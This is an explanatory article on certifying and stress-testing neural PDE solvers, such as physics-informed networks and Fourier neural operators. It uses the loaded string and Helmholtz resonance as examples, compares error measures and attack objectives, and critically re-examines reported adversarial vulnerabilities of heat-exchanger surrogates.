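# Certifying the robustness of neural PDE solvers

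## What is a neural PDE solver, and what would a certificate for one promise?

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates an unknown function, such as the temperature at every point of an engine block, to its rates of change. Scientists and engineers use PDEs to describe heat, fluids, electric fields and weather. Few PDEs have solutions that can be written as a formula, so people compute approximate ones. A numerical solver divides the domain into a fine grid and calculates the values on it, which often requires a lot of computing power. A neural PDE solver is a trained neural network that returns an approximate solution directly.

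Neural PDE solvers are attractive because they are fast. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the diffusion-sorption equation, which models how contaminants move through groundwater. A classical solver takes 59.83 seconds for a query that a trained network answers in 0.0027 seconds, not counting training time. But the network's answer comes with no indication of how wrong it might be. Can a small change in the problem make such a network badly wrong, and can anyone prove that it won't?

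### A loaded string

The one-dimensional Poisson equation is about the simplest problem that raises both questions:

$$-u''(x) = a(x) \quad \text{for } 0 < x < 1, \qquad u(0) = u(1) = 0.$$

For a taut string between two pegs, $a(x)$ is the load at position $x$, $u(x)$ is how far the string sags there, and $u''$, the second derivative of $u$, is roughly the string's curvature. A uniform load $a = 1$ gives $u(x) = x(1-x)/2$, a parabola whose lowest point hangs 1/8 below the pegs. With a single variable, the equation is strictly an ordinary differential equation. In two or three dimensions, second derivatives in each direction replace $u''$.

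The load is the *input*, the data that specifies the problem instance. For other equations, the input might be a coefficient (such as how well a material conducts heat), the boundary values, or the initial state.

### Networks for one problem and networks for many

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, takes a point in space and time and returns the solution there. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) introduced the idea in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*. For the string, the network takes a position $x$ and returns a number $v(x)$. The designer chooses the load $a(x)$ before training. Software can differentiate a network exactly, so the training program computes $-v''(x) - a(x)$ at a finite set of sampled positions and adjusts the network's weights to push that quantity towards zero, its value for the true solution. The program also pushes $v(0)$ and $v(1)$ towards zero.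 Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, make this extra step unnecessary by multiplying the network's output by a factor such as $x(1-x)$, which is zero at both pegs. A PINN needs no solved examples, but in this basic form it must be retrained for each new load.

A neural operator maps one function to another. In the string problem, it takes the entire load and returns the entire sag. It usually learns from solved examples, which are pairs $(a, u)$ where a reference solver (the method whose output counts as correct) computed $u$. In *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) trained one on the string problem with 720 random loads, each a sum of sine and cosine waves, at a resolution of 64 grid points. Once trained, a neural operator computes the sag for a new load in one pass.

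The best-known design is the Fourier neural operator, from *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020). It first expands the value of $a$ at each position into several numbers, or channels, $z(x)$. Each layer then computes

$$z_{\text{new}}(x) = \sigma\Big(W z(x) + b + \int \kappa(x-y)\, z(y)\, dy\Big),$$

and a last step turns the channels back into $u(x)$. Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and training determines $W$, $b$ and $\kappa$. The integral lets every position influence every other, which suits the physics, since a weight hung anywhere on a string moves all of it. It is also cheap. In terms of frequencies the integral becomes a multiplication, so on $N$ grid points the cost grows like $N \log N$ instead of $N^2$, as *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) explains.

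*A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning* (2023) describes the other common design, the DeepONet, as a combination of a branch network and a trunk network. The branch takes the load at a set of sensor positions and produces a list of coefficients. The trunk takes the position $x$ and produces an equally long list of values. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives $v(x)$. There are also mixtures, such as the physics-informed neural operator, which is trained on the equation in addition to, or instead of, solved examples.

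What a certificate can cover depends on the kind of network. The basic PINN does not take the load as an input, so a proof about "all its inputs" covers only the positions along one string under one load. A proof about a neural operator can also cover different loads, because the load is part of its input.

### What "parameter" means

Papers in this field use the word "parameter" for at least three different things, and "robust to parameter changes" means something different for each.

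The parameters in a "parametric PDE" are problem inputs. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) defines the solution operator as the map from a "parameter function" $a$ to the solution $u$. For time-dependent problems, *Size Lowerbounds for Deep Operator Networks* (2023) distinguishes two natural settings, one where the initial condition varies and the equation is fixed, and one where a function inside the equation varies and the initial condition is fixed.

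Machine-learning researchers also call a network's weights its parameters, so the 572.5-million-parameter weather model that Hsiang and colleagues write about has 572.5 million weights. Changing the weights gives a different network, and a certificate normally treats them as fixed after training.

Hardware settings also matter because computer arithmetic rounds, so its results depend on the precision of the numbers and even on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, which comes out as 0 in double precision with downward rounding, but as 1 if the subtraction is done first. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, a standard activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic, does decrease in places when computed with 32-bit numbers. Less conventional hardware introduces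 other disturbances. *Trainable Photonic Measurement for Physics-Informed PDE Learning* (2026) simulates an optical circuit as part of the solver and tests it by adding noise to the circuit's measured features.

Problem inputs are the main subject here. Weights stay fixed, and hardware matters where rounding could undermine a proof.

### Residual and solution error

Suppose a network returns $v$ for the load $a$, and the true sag is $u$. There are two natural measures of how wrong $v$ is, and Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, define them side by side. The *residual* is what remains when $v$ goes into the equation:

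$$r(x) = -v''(x) - a(x).$$

The *solution error* is the distance between $v$ and $u$. The user cares about this error, but evaluating it directly requires knowing $u$. The residual can be computed from just the network and the load.

The solution error and the residual can differ greatly in size. For example, suppose the network's output under the uniform load is the true sag plus a small ripple, $v(x) = u(x) + 0.001\sin(10\pi x)$. The solution error never exceeds 0.001, which is less than 1% of the deepest sag. But differentiating the ripple twice multiplies its amplitude by $(10\pi)^2 \approx 987$, so the residual reaches 0.987, almost as large as the load.

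In the other direction the string is well behaved. Subtracting the equation for $u$ from the one for $v$ shows that the error $e = v - u$ satisfies $-e'' = r$, which means that the residual acts on the error exactly as a load acts on the string. A load of 1 produces a sag of at most 1/8, so

$$\text{largest error} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{8} \times \text{largest residual} \;+\; \text{largest error at the pegs}.$$

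The number 1/8 is the *stability constant* of this equation for this way of measuring. Other equations have much worse ones.

"Largest" depends on how we measure the size of an error. The *maximum norm* of a function $f$ is the greatest value of $|f(x)|$ anywhere in the domain. The $L^2$ *norm* is $\big(\int f(x)^2 dx\big)^{1/2}$, a kind of average. An error of size 1 on a stretch of string one ten-thousandth long has maximum norm 1 and $L^2$ norm 0.01. Someone worried about a hot spot or a stress fracture wants a bound on the maximum norm, because a small $L^2$ bound alone does not rule out the hot spot.

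### Four things a certificate can bound

A *certificate* is a computed bound together with a proof that it holds for every point or input in a stated set. Hsiang and colleagues certify four properties of neural operators:

1. **A maximum over a region.** For one input, the network's output stays below some value everywhere in the region. Their example is the highest temperature that the weather model predicts anywhere in California on a particular afternoon.
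2. **The spread of outputs over a set of inputs.** For every load in the set, the output stays between a lower curve and an upper curve.
3. **The residual.** For one input, the output violates the equation by at most a stated amount over the whole domain. Separate bounds cover the boundary and initial conditions.
4. **The solution error.** For one input, the output lies within a stated distance of the true solution.

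The set of changed inputs in the second property is the *perturbation set*, and the certificate must specify it. For the string, Hsiang and colleagues start from the load $\sin(2\pi x) + \tfrac12\cos(4\pi x)$ and allow any load that stays within 0.001 of it everywhere and whose slope never exceeds about 12.6. They also limit the second derivative. The slope limit is needed because a verifier evaluates functions at finitely many positions and must bound how much the load can vary between them. The certificate doesn't cover a load that exceeds the slope limit, even if it stays within 0.001 of the original.

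Only the solution error measures accuracy, and in this work it is given for one load at a time. A narrow spread does not imply accuracy. A network that predicts zero sag for every load has zero spread but is useless, while a perfect solver must have some spread because the true sag changes with the load.

Eiras and colleagues call a PINN a globally correct approximation if its residual and its errors in the initial and boundary conditions each stay within a chosen tolerance over the entire domain. They bound the residual because no general method bounds the solution error for every PDE.

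### Why the truth lies between the sample and the certificate

Let $M$ be the true worst case of any of these quantities. Testing evaluates a sample of points or inputs and reports the largest value found, which is at most $M$ because the sample may miss the worst case. A verifier must cover infinitely many cases at once. At each step, it replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler set that contains it, so its final bound is at least $M$. A method is *sound* if its bounds are never smaller than the true worst case.

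For the perturbed loads above, Hsiang and colleagues tried 4,096 candidates and found two whose outputs differ by at least 0.000096. CROWN, a sound method, took about half an hour to show that the outputs differ by no more than 0.00047. Interval bound propagation, which is also sound but cruder, gave a bound of 0.0054 in about half a second. A certified bound's *tightness* is its distance from the largest value anyone has found, and it can differ by a factor of ten or more between two sound methods on the same network. The gap is small in the California forecast, where the highest sampled temperature was 47.194 °C and the certified upper bound was 47.240 °C.

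Without a certificate, we can't tell how far a sampled value lies below $M$. Eiras and colleagues estimated the largest residual of a published diffusion-sorption PINN at 0.0011 using ten thousand random points and at 21.09 using a million.

A sampled error can prove only that a network fails a tolerance, and a certified bound can prove only that it passes. If the tolerance is 0.01, a sampled error of 0.02 proves that the network fails, a certified bound of 0.008 proves that it passes, and a certified bound of 0.03 proves neither. Haugen and colleagues call their guarantee "a true but often pessimistic estimate". On the string, where the exact solution is available for comparison, one of Hsiang and colleagues' operators had a largest error of 0.0031 and a certified bound of 0.0162. Some verifiers, called *complete*, always reach a yes or a no, but they become too slow as networks grow.

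A soundness guarantee also applies only to the mathematical version of the network that the verifier analyzes. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that verifiers prove their bounds for the full-precision network, whereas the deployed network rounds at every step.

### What a numerical solver offers for comparison

Certificates for neural networks try to match the evidence of accuracy that numerical solvers already have. Many numerical solvers work iteratively and stop when the residual falls below a user-set tolerance. As Eiras and colleagues point out, that residual is for the equations on the grid, while their bound for a PINN applies to the continuous function. Theory also provides an *a priori* result, available before the solver runs, that predicts how fast the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. An *a posteriori* error estimate uses the computed solution to work out how far it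 can be from the true one.

A priori guarantees are mostly unavailable for neural networks. Theorems show that accurate networks exist, but training may not find them. Haugen and colleagues cite results showing that, for some optimisation problems, no algorithm can reliably get closer to the optimum than a certain threshold. The network therefore usually has to be checked after training.

Ordinary practice with numerical solvers is weaker than this theory suggests. Engineers often refine the mesh a few times and see whether the answer settles. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, planted five one-line bugs in a correct program for the electric field around a heart catheter. The answers from all five versions settled, one of them 0.2% away from the true impedance. This happened because a solver for the wrong equation converges as smoothly as a solver for the right one.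 A separate checker, which compared each output with a written statement of the problem, caught all five.

The same checker works on neural networks because it needs only their output. For networks that predicted the coefficients of a small set of precomputed solution shapes, its intervals contained the true impedance in every test. Statistical intervals with a nominal 90% coverage contained it in none of the 14 tests outside the training range. Their guarantee holds on average over inputs like those used for calibration, and these inputs were different. With Fourier neural operators on a uniform grid, the checker's bounds were just as valid but almost uninformative. True impedances ranged from 30 to 264 ohms, and the certified lower bounds never exceeded 0.14. Dovelos attributes this mainly to the grid, whose 0.2 mm spacing cannot resolve the field at the electrode's edge. Even the tightest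 of these intervals bounds only the error in solving the stated equation, and experiments are needed to test whether that equation describes heart tissue.

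## How much should the answer change when an input changes slightly?

A photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat after a few pixels change, so a robust image classifier should give the same answer as before. But the true solution of a PDE usually changes when an input changes, sometimes by a lot, and a correct network's output has to change with it. So we can't say that a neural PDE solver is too sensitive to a small perturbation until we know how much the true solution changes.

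### Well-posed and well-conditioned

In 1902 Jacques Hadamard proposed three conditions for a *well-posed* problem: a solution exists, there is only one, and it varies continuously with data such as the boundary values. Continuity means that you can keep the change in the solution as small as you like by making the change in the input small enough. How small the input change must be depends on the problem's *conditioning*, which is how far the solution moves for a given change in the input. A well-posed problem can still be so badly conditioned that altering the fourth digit of an input completely changes the answer.

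The loaded string is well-posed and also well-conditioned. Suppose the load changes from $a$ to $a + \delta$, where $|\delta(x)|$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$. The extra load changes the sag in the same way that a residual produces an error, with the same constant, so the sag moves by at most $\varepsilon/8$. A uniform extra load of $\varepsilon$ reaches this bound. Most other changes move the sag much less, because the string smooths out rapid variation. For example, an extra load of $\varepsilon \sin(10\pi x)$ moves it by only about $\varepsilon/987$.

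### An equation near resonance

The Helmholtz equation describes waves at a single fixed frequency, such as the sound in a room while a loudspeaker plays a steady tone. In one dimension it is

$$-u''(x) - k^2 u(x) = a(x), \qquad 0 \le x < 1,$$

where the number $k$ increases with the frequency. The periodic version requires $u$ and its slope to match at the two ends, as if the interval were bent into a ring.

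Take the forcing $a(x) = \cos(2\pi x)$, which is one full wave around the ring, and try a solution of the same shape, $u(x) = A\cos(2\pi x)$. Differentiating twice multiplies the cosine by $-4\pi^2$, so the left side becomes $(4\pi^2 - k^2)A\cos(2\pi x)$. It equals the forcing when

$$A = \frac{1}{4\pi^2 - k^2}.$$

Since $4\pi^2 \approx 39.4784$, the denominator nearly vanishes when $k$ is close to $2\pi \approx 6.28319$.

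| $k$ | $4\pi^2 - k^2$ | Amplitude $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.478 | 0.29 |
| 6.28 | 0.0400 | 25 |
| 6.283 | 0.00233 | 429 |
| 6.2832 | −0.000185 | −5,416 |

Increasing $k$ from 6.28 to 6.283, a change of about 0.05%, multiplies the solution by about 17. The next step in the table changes $k$ by only 0.003%, but it crosses the resonance, so the solution flips sign and becomes more than twelve times larger in magnitude. At exactly $k = 2\pi$, this forcing has no periodic solution. Any forcing that does have one has infinitely many, because adding any multiple of $\cos(2\pi x)$ gives another. The problem is therefore ill-posed at $2\pi$, while at 6.283 it is well-posed but badly conditioned.

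The solution can also be sensitive to the forcing while $k$ stays fixed. A forcing wave $\cos(2\pi n x)$ produces a response of amplitude $1/((2\pi n)^2 - k^2)$. At $k = 6.28$, adding $0.001\cos(2\pi x)$ to the forcing moves the solution by 0.025, while adding $0.001\cos(4\pi x)$ moves it by 0.0000084, roughly 3,000 times less. Hsiang and colleagues derive a formula for the largest movement that a forcing change of size $\varepsilon$ can cause, whatever its shape. At $k = 6.28$ this is about $32\varepsilon$, some 250 times the figure for the string.

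None of this has anything to do with neural networks. If an engineer knows $k$ only to within 0.05%, the exact solution is itself uncertain by a factor of up to 17 in this range, and no surrogate can remove that uncertainty. (A *surrogate* is a fast substitute for the reference solver, such as a neural operator.)

### When a steady output is a bad sign

A surrogate that returned an amplitude of 25 at both $k = 6.28$ and $k = 6.283$ would look robust because its output didn't change, but its error at the second value would be about 404.

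Suppose the true solutions for two inputs differ by $D$, but the network's outputs for them differ by only $d < D$. Then the network's errors on the two inputs add up to at least $D - d$, so at least one of the errors is $(D - d)/2$ or larger. If a certified bound on how much the network's outputs can differ is smaller than $D$, it therefore proves that the network is wrong on at least one of the inputs.

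In Hsiang and colleagues' Helmholtz experiment, a small change in the input should produce a much larger change in the output. They set $k^2 = (8\pi)^2 - 0.02$, just below another resonance, where the equation multiplies a forcing wave $\cos(8\pi x)$ by 50. If 0.001 of this wave is added to the forcing in one input and subtracted in another, the true solutions differ by 0.1. The largest difference their search found between the network's outputs was 0.0997, so the network reacts about as strongly as it should. Their certified bound on this difference was 0.137. A bound of 0.01 would have looked far better, but it would have meant that the network had failed to learn the resonance.

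The network tested on the string seems to react too weakly to at least one kind of change. The true sag at the middle of the string differs by 0.00025 between adding a uniform load of 0.001 and subtracting it. The search included both of these loads among its 4,096 candidates, but no two candidates gave outputs that differed by as much as 0.0001 on the network's grid. The network must be wrong by at least 0.000076 on one of the two loads. This does little harm in practice, since the network's largest error on a typical test load is already about 0.0008. A likely cause is that the training loads were sums of sine and cosine waves with no constant part, so the network had no examples of a uniform extra load.

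Even with suitable examples, ordinary training doesn't directly control how a network responds to changes. Suppose a surrogate for the string takes a uniform load of size $c$ and predicts that the middle sags by $c/8 + 0.001\sin(1000c)$. Its error there never exceeds 0.001. But the sag should increase by 0.125 per unit of load, and the surrogate's rate of change swings between −0.875 and 1.125. Most training programs minimize a loss that depends only on output values, so this error in the rate of change barely affects it. *Sensitivity-Constrained Fourier Neural Operators for Forward and Inverse Problems* (2025) makes this criticism of neural-operator training and adds a loss term for the derivatives of the output with respect to the problem's parameters. *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026) takes the correct derivatives from the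 numerical solver and trains the network on a sample of them.

### The error operator and three kinds of attack

What should stay small, then, is the gap between the network and the true solution as the input changes. Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, turns this into a definition. Write $F(a)$ for the network's output on input $a$ and $G(a)$ for the correct solution. The *error operator* is the map

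$$E(a) = F(a) - G(a).$$

Sun treats the size of $E(a)$ at a fixed input as a matter of generalization, and the growth of $E$ under a perturbation as a matter of robustness. In practice, we compute $E$ using a numerical solver in place of $G$, so any mistake in the solver carries over into $E$. Each of Dovelos's five planted bugs would have made $E$ wrong without any visible warning.

An *attack* is a search through the perturbation set for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage. The result depends on how the attacker measures damage, and Sun compares three objectives:

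- $D_{\text{own}}(\delta) = \|F(a+\delta) - F(a)\|$, the change from the network's own clean output, where "clean" means without the perturbation;
- $D_{\text{old}}(\delta) = \|F(a+\delta) - G(a)\|$, the distance from the old solution;
- $D_{\text{new}}(\delta) = \|F(a+\delta) - G(a+\delta)\|$, the distance from the solution recomputed for the perturbed input.

Attacks on classifiers use something like $D_{\text{old}}$, and for them it's a sensible choice because the correct label stays the same. For a PDE, only $D_{\text{new}}$ is an error. The Helmholtz equation at $k = 6.28$ shows how far apart the three can be. Let the forcing grow by 1%, from $\cos(2\pi x)$ to $1.01\cos(2\pi x)$, so that the true amplitude rises by 0.25, from 24.99 to 25.24. Here are four imaginary surrogates, of which the first three are exactly right on the original forcing:

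| Surrogate | New amplitude | $D_{\text{own}}$ | $D_{\text{old}}$ | $D_{\text{new}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 25.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output never changes | 24.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Moves the wrong way | 24.74 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.25 too low | 24.99 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The frozen surrogate gets a perfect score on both $D_{\text{own}}$ and $D_{\text{old}}$. On each measure, the exact surrogate also scores the same as the one whose output moves the wrong way.

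Maximizing $D_{\text{new}}$ takes a lot of computation because the attacker must run the solver again for every perturbation tried. Searching instead for inputs on which the network's output has a large residual requires no solver. But many neural operators for time-dependent problems return only the final state, so the time derivative in the residual can't be computed from the output. In Sun's experiments on three standard equations, attacks that maximized $D_{\text{new}}$ generally found the largest errors.

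### The network's own Lipschitz constant

A *Lipschitz constant* for the network is a number $K$ such that

$$\|F(a+\delta) - F(a)\| \le K\|\delta\|$$

for all the inputs under consideration. For classifiers a small $K$ is evidence of robustness, and Sun points out that some work on neural operators reports a local version of it as a measure of stability.

A small Lipschitz constant $K$ is neither necessary nor sufficient for a PDE surrogate to be accurate. An exact surrogate for the Helmholtz equation at $k = 6.283$ has a $K$ of at least 429, while a network that ignores its input has $K = 0$ however large its error is.

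One of Sun's training experiments produced a network close to the second case. The experiment used the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional model of a viscous fluid, where the input is the initial velocity and the output is the velocity at a later time. Sun trained one network on randomly perturbed inputs paired with the solutions for the unperturbed ones, in effect training it not to react. Sun then measured the *gain*, the largest output change per unit of a very small input change, and averaged it over 25 inputs. The solver's gain was 3.8. The network trained not to react had a gain of 3.2, the lowest of the six networks compared. But the gain of its error operator was 4.1, against 2.4 for the ordinary network, so its error grew faster under perturbation even though its output changed less.

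### The Jacobian-error measure

The derivative of the error operator determines how fast the error can grow when the input changes very slightly. On a grid, the input and output are lists of numbers, and this derivative is a matrix $J$, called the *Jacobian*. Each entry of $J$ is the rate at which the error at one output point changes with one input value. $J$ is the network's Jacobian minus the solver's, so it is small when the network and solver respond alike to input changes, even if both respond strongly.

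Let $e = E(a)$ be the error already present before the perturbation. After a small perturbation $\delta$ the error is approximately $e + J\delta$, and half its squared size is

$$\tfrac12\|e + J\delta\|^2 = \tfrac12\|e\|^2 + \langle J^{\top}e,\, \delta\rangle + \tfrac12\|J\delta\|^2.$$

Here $J^{\top}$ is $J$ with its rows and columns swapped, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The last term is negligible for a very small $\delta$, and the middle term is largest when $\delta$ points along $J^{\top}e$. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can therefore raise the half-squared error by about $\varepsilon\|J^{\top}e\|$, and Sun uses $\|J^{\top}e\|$ as the measure of local robustness.

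The perturbation with the largest gain under $J$ may not be the one that increases the error most. Suppose that the input and output each consist of two numbers, the present error is $(1, 0)$, and $J$ multiplies changes in the first input by 1 and changes in the second by 10. Changing the second input by 0.01 turns the error into $(1, 0.1)$, which has length 1.005. Changing the first by 0.01 gives $(1.01, 0)$, which has length 1.01. The second input has ten times the gain, but it changes the error in a perpendicular direction, so a small change adds little length. For a change of 0.1, the second input produces the longer error, 1.41 compared with 1.10.

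The measure is reliable only for small changes. For example, at $k = 6.28$ the Helmholtz amplitude is rising at a rate of about 7,800 per unit of $k$, which predicts an increase of 24 by $k = 6.283$, but the actual increase is 404. The measure can also miss errors that grow quickly nearby, because $J^{\top}e$ is zero wherever the network is exactly right.

Sun checked the candidate measures against the damage done by actual attacks that maximized $D_{\text{new}}$. For Burgers, with six networks and 25 inputs each, the correlations on logarithmic scales were:

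| Measure | Smallest perturbations | Largest perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-error measure, $\lVert J^{\top}e\rVert$ | 0.997 | 0.601 |
| Largest gain of the error operator | 0.963 | 0.587 |
| Largest gain of the network alone | −0.266 | 0.016 |

The network's own gain did not predict the damage here, but it did better on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. For the largest perturbations, its correlation with the damage was 0.80, compared with 0.63 for the Jacobian-error measure, though this test used only 20 inputs and one network. Perhaps the outputs of the network and the solver no longer change together under perturbations that large, so the error depends mostly on how much the network's output changes.

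### A bound in three terms

Even though it doesn't measure accuracy, a bound on the network's own change can be one ingredient of a bound on its error. Adding and subtracting the outputs for the original input gives

$$F(a+\delta) - G(a+\delta) = \big[F(a) - G(a)\big] + \big[F(a+\delta) - F(a)\big] - \big[G(a+\delta) - G(a)\big].$$

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so

$$\|E(a+\delta)\| \;\le\; \underbrace{\|F(a) - G(a)\|}_{\text{clean error}} + \underbrace{\|F(a+\delta) - F(a)\|}_{\text{network's change}} + \underbrace{\|G(a+\delta) - G(a)\|}_{\text{true solution's change}}.$$

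This is useful because each term can be bounded separately. For the string, Hsiang and colleagues certified a clean error of at most 0.0162 for one network and a spread of at most 0.00047 for another. For perturbations of at most 0.001, the true sag changes by at most 0.000125. If one network had both certificates, its error would be at most 0.0168 for every load in the perturbation set. Nearly all of that bound is the clean error, and the other two terms together add less than 0.0006.

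Near a resonance, the three-term bound can greatly overestimate a network's error. In Hsiang and colleagues' Helmholtz problem, adding 0.001 of the resonant wave moves the true solution by 0.05. A perfect network's output would also move by 0.05, so the two movements would cancel and its error would stay at zero. The bound would still be 0.1, because it adds the two movements to the clean error of zero.

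The same three numbers can't give a tighter bound. In the table of imaginary surrogates, the exact surrogate and the one that moves the wrong way both have a clean error of 0, a network change of 0.25 and a true change of 0.25, so the bound is 0.5 for both. The exact surrogate has no error, while the other has an error of exactly 0.5. A tighter bound needs information about whether the network and the solution move in the same direction.

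For Burgers, Sun measured the local gains of the solver and an ordinary network at 25 inputs, though these measurements are not certificates. The solver's largest gain averaged 3.76 and the network's 3.46, so bounding the two changes separately lets the error grow by up to 7.2 per unit of perturbation. The largest gain of their difference averaged 2.37, so even a verifier that computed both separate gains perfectly would give a bound about three times too large here.

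Bounding the difference between the network's change and the true solution's change is harder than bounding each one separately. A verifier can pass bounds through a network layer by layer, but a bound on the true solution's change usually comes from a separate theorem about the equation. The theorem limits the size of that change but doesn't give its direction, so the verifier can't use it to show that the two changes partly cancel. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially with time, so an error bound that adds the size of the true solution's change can soon become too large to be useful.

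## Do small perturbations cause large errors in trained solvers?

Deliberately chosen input changes can multiply a trained solver's error several times, but it is less clear whether small changes can cause large errors. In many published tests the changes were not small, and some of the most striking reported errors include changes in output that the true solution would also show. So for each result we need to know how far the attacker could move the input and whether anyone recomputed the true solution for the changed input.

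Adesoji and Chen (2022) ran an early test in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators*. According to Sun's summary, they found that the error can grow significantly as the allowed perturbation grows. They compared the network with a solver for the Navier–Stokes equations. For Burgers and for Darcy flow (fluid seeping through porous ground), they instead used the stored solution for the nearest input in a precomputed collection. This saves solver runs, but the reference stays fixed, as in $D_{\text{old}}$, until a different stored input becomes the nearest, so even a perfect network can appear to make an error. Sun tried the same method with collections of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 solutions, and these attacks usually found smaller true errors than attacks that reran the solver.

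### Changing a few inputs of a heat exchanger

The most alarming figures come from *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies surrogates for a heat exchanger, a channel where a moving fluid picks up heat from the wall. Engineers hope to use such surrogates in "digital twins", models of a plant that run alongside it on live sensor readings.

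Each input consists of 102 numbers: the fluid's velocity and temperature at the inlet, and the heat flux at 100 positions along the wall. The output is the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. The training data came from 1,236 runs of a conventional fluid-dynamics program, each taking 45 to 90 minutes. Another 310 runs served as test cases.

The team trained four networks related to DeepONet. S-DeepONet processes the heat-flux values in sequence with a recurrent network. POD-DeepONet builds its output by adding up 32 fixed shapes extracted from the training solutions. MIMONet and NOMAD combine input and position information and pass it through another network. The four networks' average test errors were between 1.28% and 1.52%.

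The attack replaced up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the 102 numbers, using a search that needs only the network's outputs. This table gives the share of test cases in which the search moved the output by more than 30%, along with the largest movement it found:

| Network | Clean error | 1 input changed | 3 inputs | 10 inputs | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1.34% | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
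| NOMAD | 1.28% | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| S-DeepONet | 1.45% | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 62.8% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.52% | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 37.0% |

Changing one input never moved any network's output by more than 40%. Changing three inputs moved S-DeepONet's output by more than 40% in 77.7% of cases, but never moved any other network's output that much. Random replacements within the same limits moved the output by more than 30% in fewer than 9% of cases for each network.

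Roy and colleagues summarize these results as a rise in error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%.

### How much of the movement is error?

They did not recompute the flow for the changed inputs. Their methods section defines the score as

$$\frac{\|F(a+\delta) - F(a)\|}{\|F(a)\|},$$

which is $D_{\text{own}}$ divided by the size of the clean output. A score of 63% therefore means that the network's prediction moved by 63%, not that it was wrong by 63%.

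Roy and colleagues prove a theorem about a network whose outputs and derivatives both approach those of the true solution operator. The change in the output that an attacker can cause then approaches a fixed positive value, which depends on how sensitive the true solution is. They interpret this as proof that accurate networks are inevitably vulnerable. But an exact solver's output would change by the same amount, so by this measure it is vulnerable too.

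The search also changed only a few inputs, but the changes could be large. It could replace an input with any value within one standard deviation of the training mean, regardless of the input's original value. Inlet velocities in the data range from 4.0 to 5.0 metres per second, and replacements could range from 4.25 to 4.77, so a single replacement could raise the velocity by 19%. A replacement could also change the inlet temperature by more than 45 °C.

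Every successful one-input attack on three of the four networks, and 79% of those on S-DeepONet, changed the inlet velocity or temperature. The new value was always well inside the training range, so the changed input was an ordinary operating condition, much like the test cases on which these networks were accurate on average. The true flow would also change considerably. Pressure differences in a moving fluid typically grow in proportion to something between the speed and its square, so raising the speed by 19% can raise them by up to 42%. Despite the networks' different designs, successful attacks on a single inlet value changed their outputs by similar average amounts, from 25% to 29%, as we would expect if all four were following the true solution.

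One result, however, suggests that these large output changes are network errors rather than changes in the true solution. Single-input changes that changed S-DeepONet's output by more than 30% did the same to the other networks only 2% to 6% of the time, whereas a change in the true solution should appear in every accurate network. But the comparison is hard to interpret because input changes found for MIMONet succeeded on MIMONet itself only 12.5% of the time.

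Roy and colleagues also stress that every successful one-input attack passed a standard check for abnormal outputs. If the changed input is an ordinary operating condition, a correct output would pass too.

S-DeepONet's response to changes in the heat flux looks more like error. Every training profile is half a sine wave, which is zero at both ends of the wall. The search used the same mean and standard deviation for all 100 positions, so the new value at any position was between 6,285 and 18,891 watts per square metre. On S-DeepONet, the search tended to pick the last few positions, creating a spike where every training profile is close to zero. About half of the successful three-input attacks on this network changed only heat-flux values. Those attacks changed the output by 43% on average, even though three spikes of the largest allowed size would add only about 4% to 11% to the total heat.

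POD-DeepONet's output hardly depends on the heat flux, but its test error is almost as low as the others'. This suggests that the true pressure and velocity don't depend much on the heat flux in this benchmark, in which case most of S-DeepONet's 43% is error. New simulations of the attacked inputs could show how much of it is.

The scores mean something different if a sensor gives a false reading while the plant itself is unchanged, the case Roy and colleagues have in mind. The original solution is then still correct for the plant, so a prediction that moves by 40% is wrong by roughly 40%. But the same false velocity would also mislead a conventional solver. In this case the scores measure how much error a bad reading can cause, and much of that error would occur with any accurate model.

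Comparing 1.5% to 63% is also a problem because the two figures seem to use different scales. Pressures in the training data range from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, a spread of about 4%. The reported movements in pressure average between 51% and 73%, which in pascals would put the predictions tens of thousands of pascals outside that range. These percentages make more sense on the scale used for training, where each output runs from −1 to 1. The clean errors, however, are in physical units. On the training scale, the networks' mean squared error on held-out data was 0.012 to 0.014, so a typical value was wrong by about 0.11. Since the values are at most about 1 in size, the clean error on this scale was at least about 11%. The attacks may therefore have multiplied the error by much less than the reported factor of 25 to 42, even if all of the movement was error.

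### Why did the four networks respond so differently?

Roy and colleagues explain the differences by two factors: how concentrated a network's sensitivity is in a few inputs, and how large it is. Let $s_i$ be the size of the change in the whole output per unit change in input $i$, for very small changes. They measure concentration by the *effective perturbation dimension*,

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i s_i\big)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

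$d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of inputs that matter. If the output depends equally on $k$ of the 102 inputs and on no others, $d_{\text{eff}} = k$.

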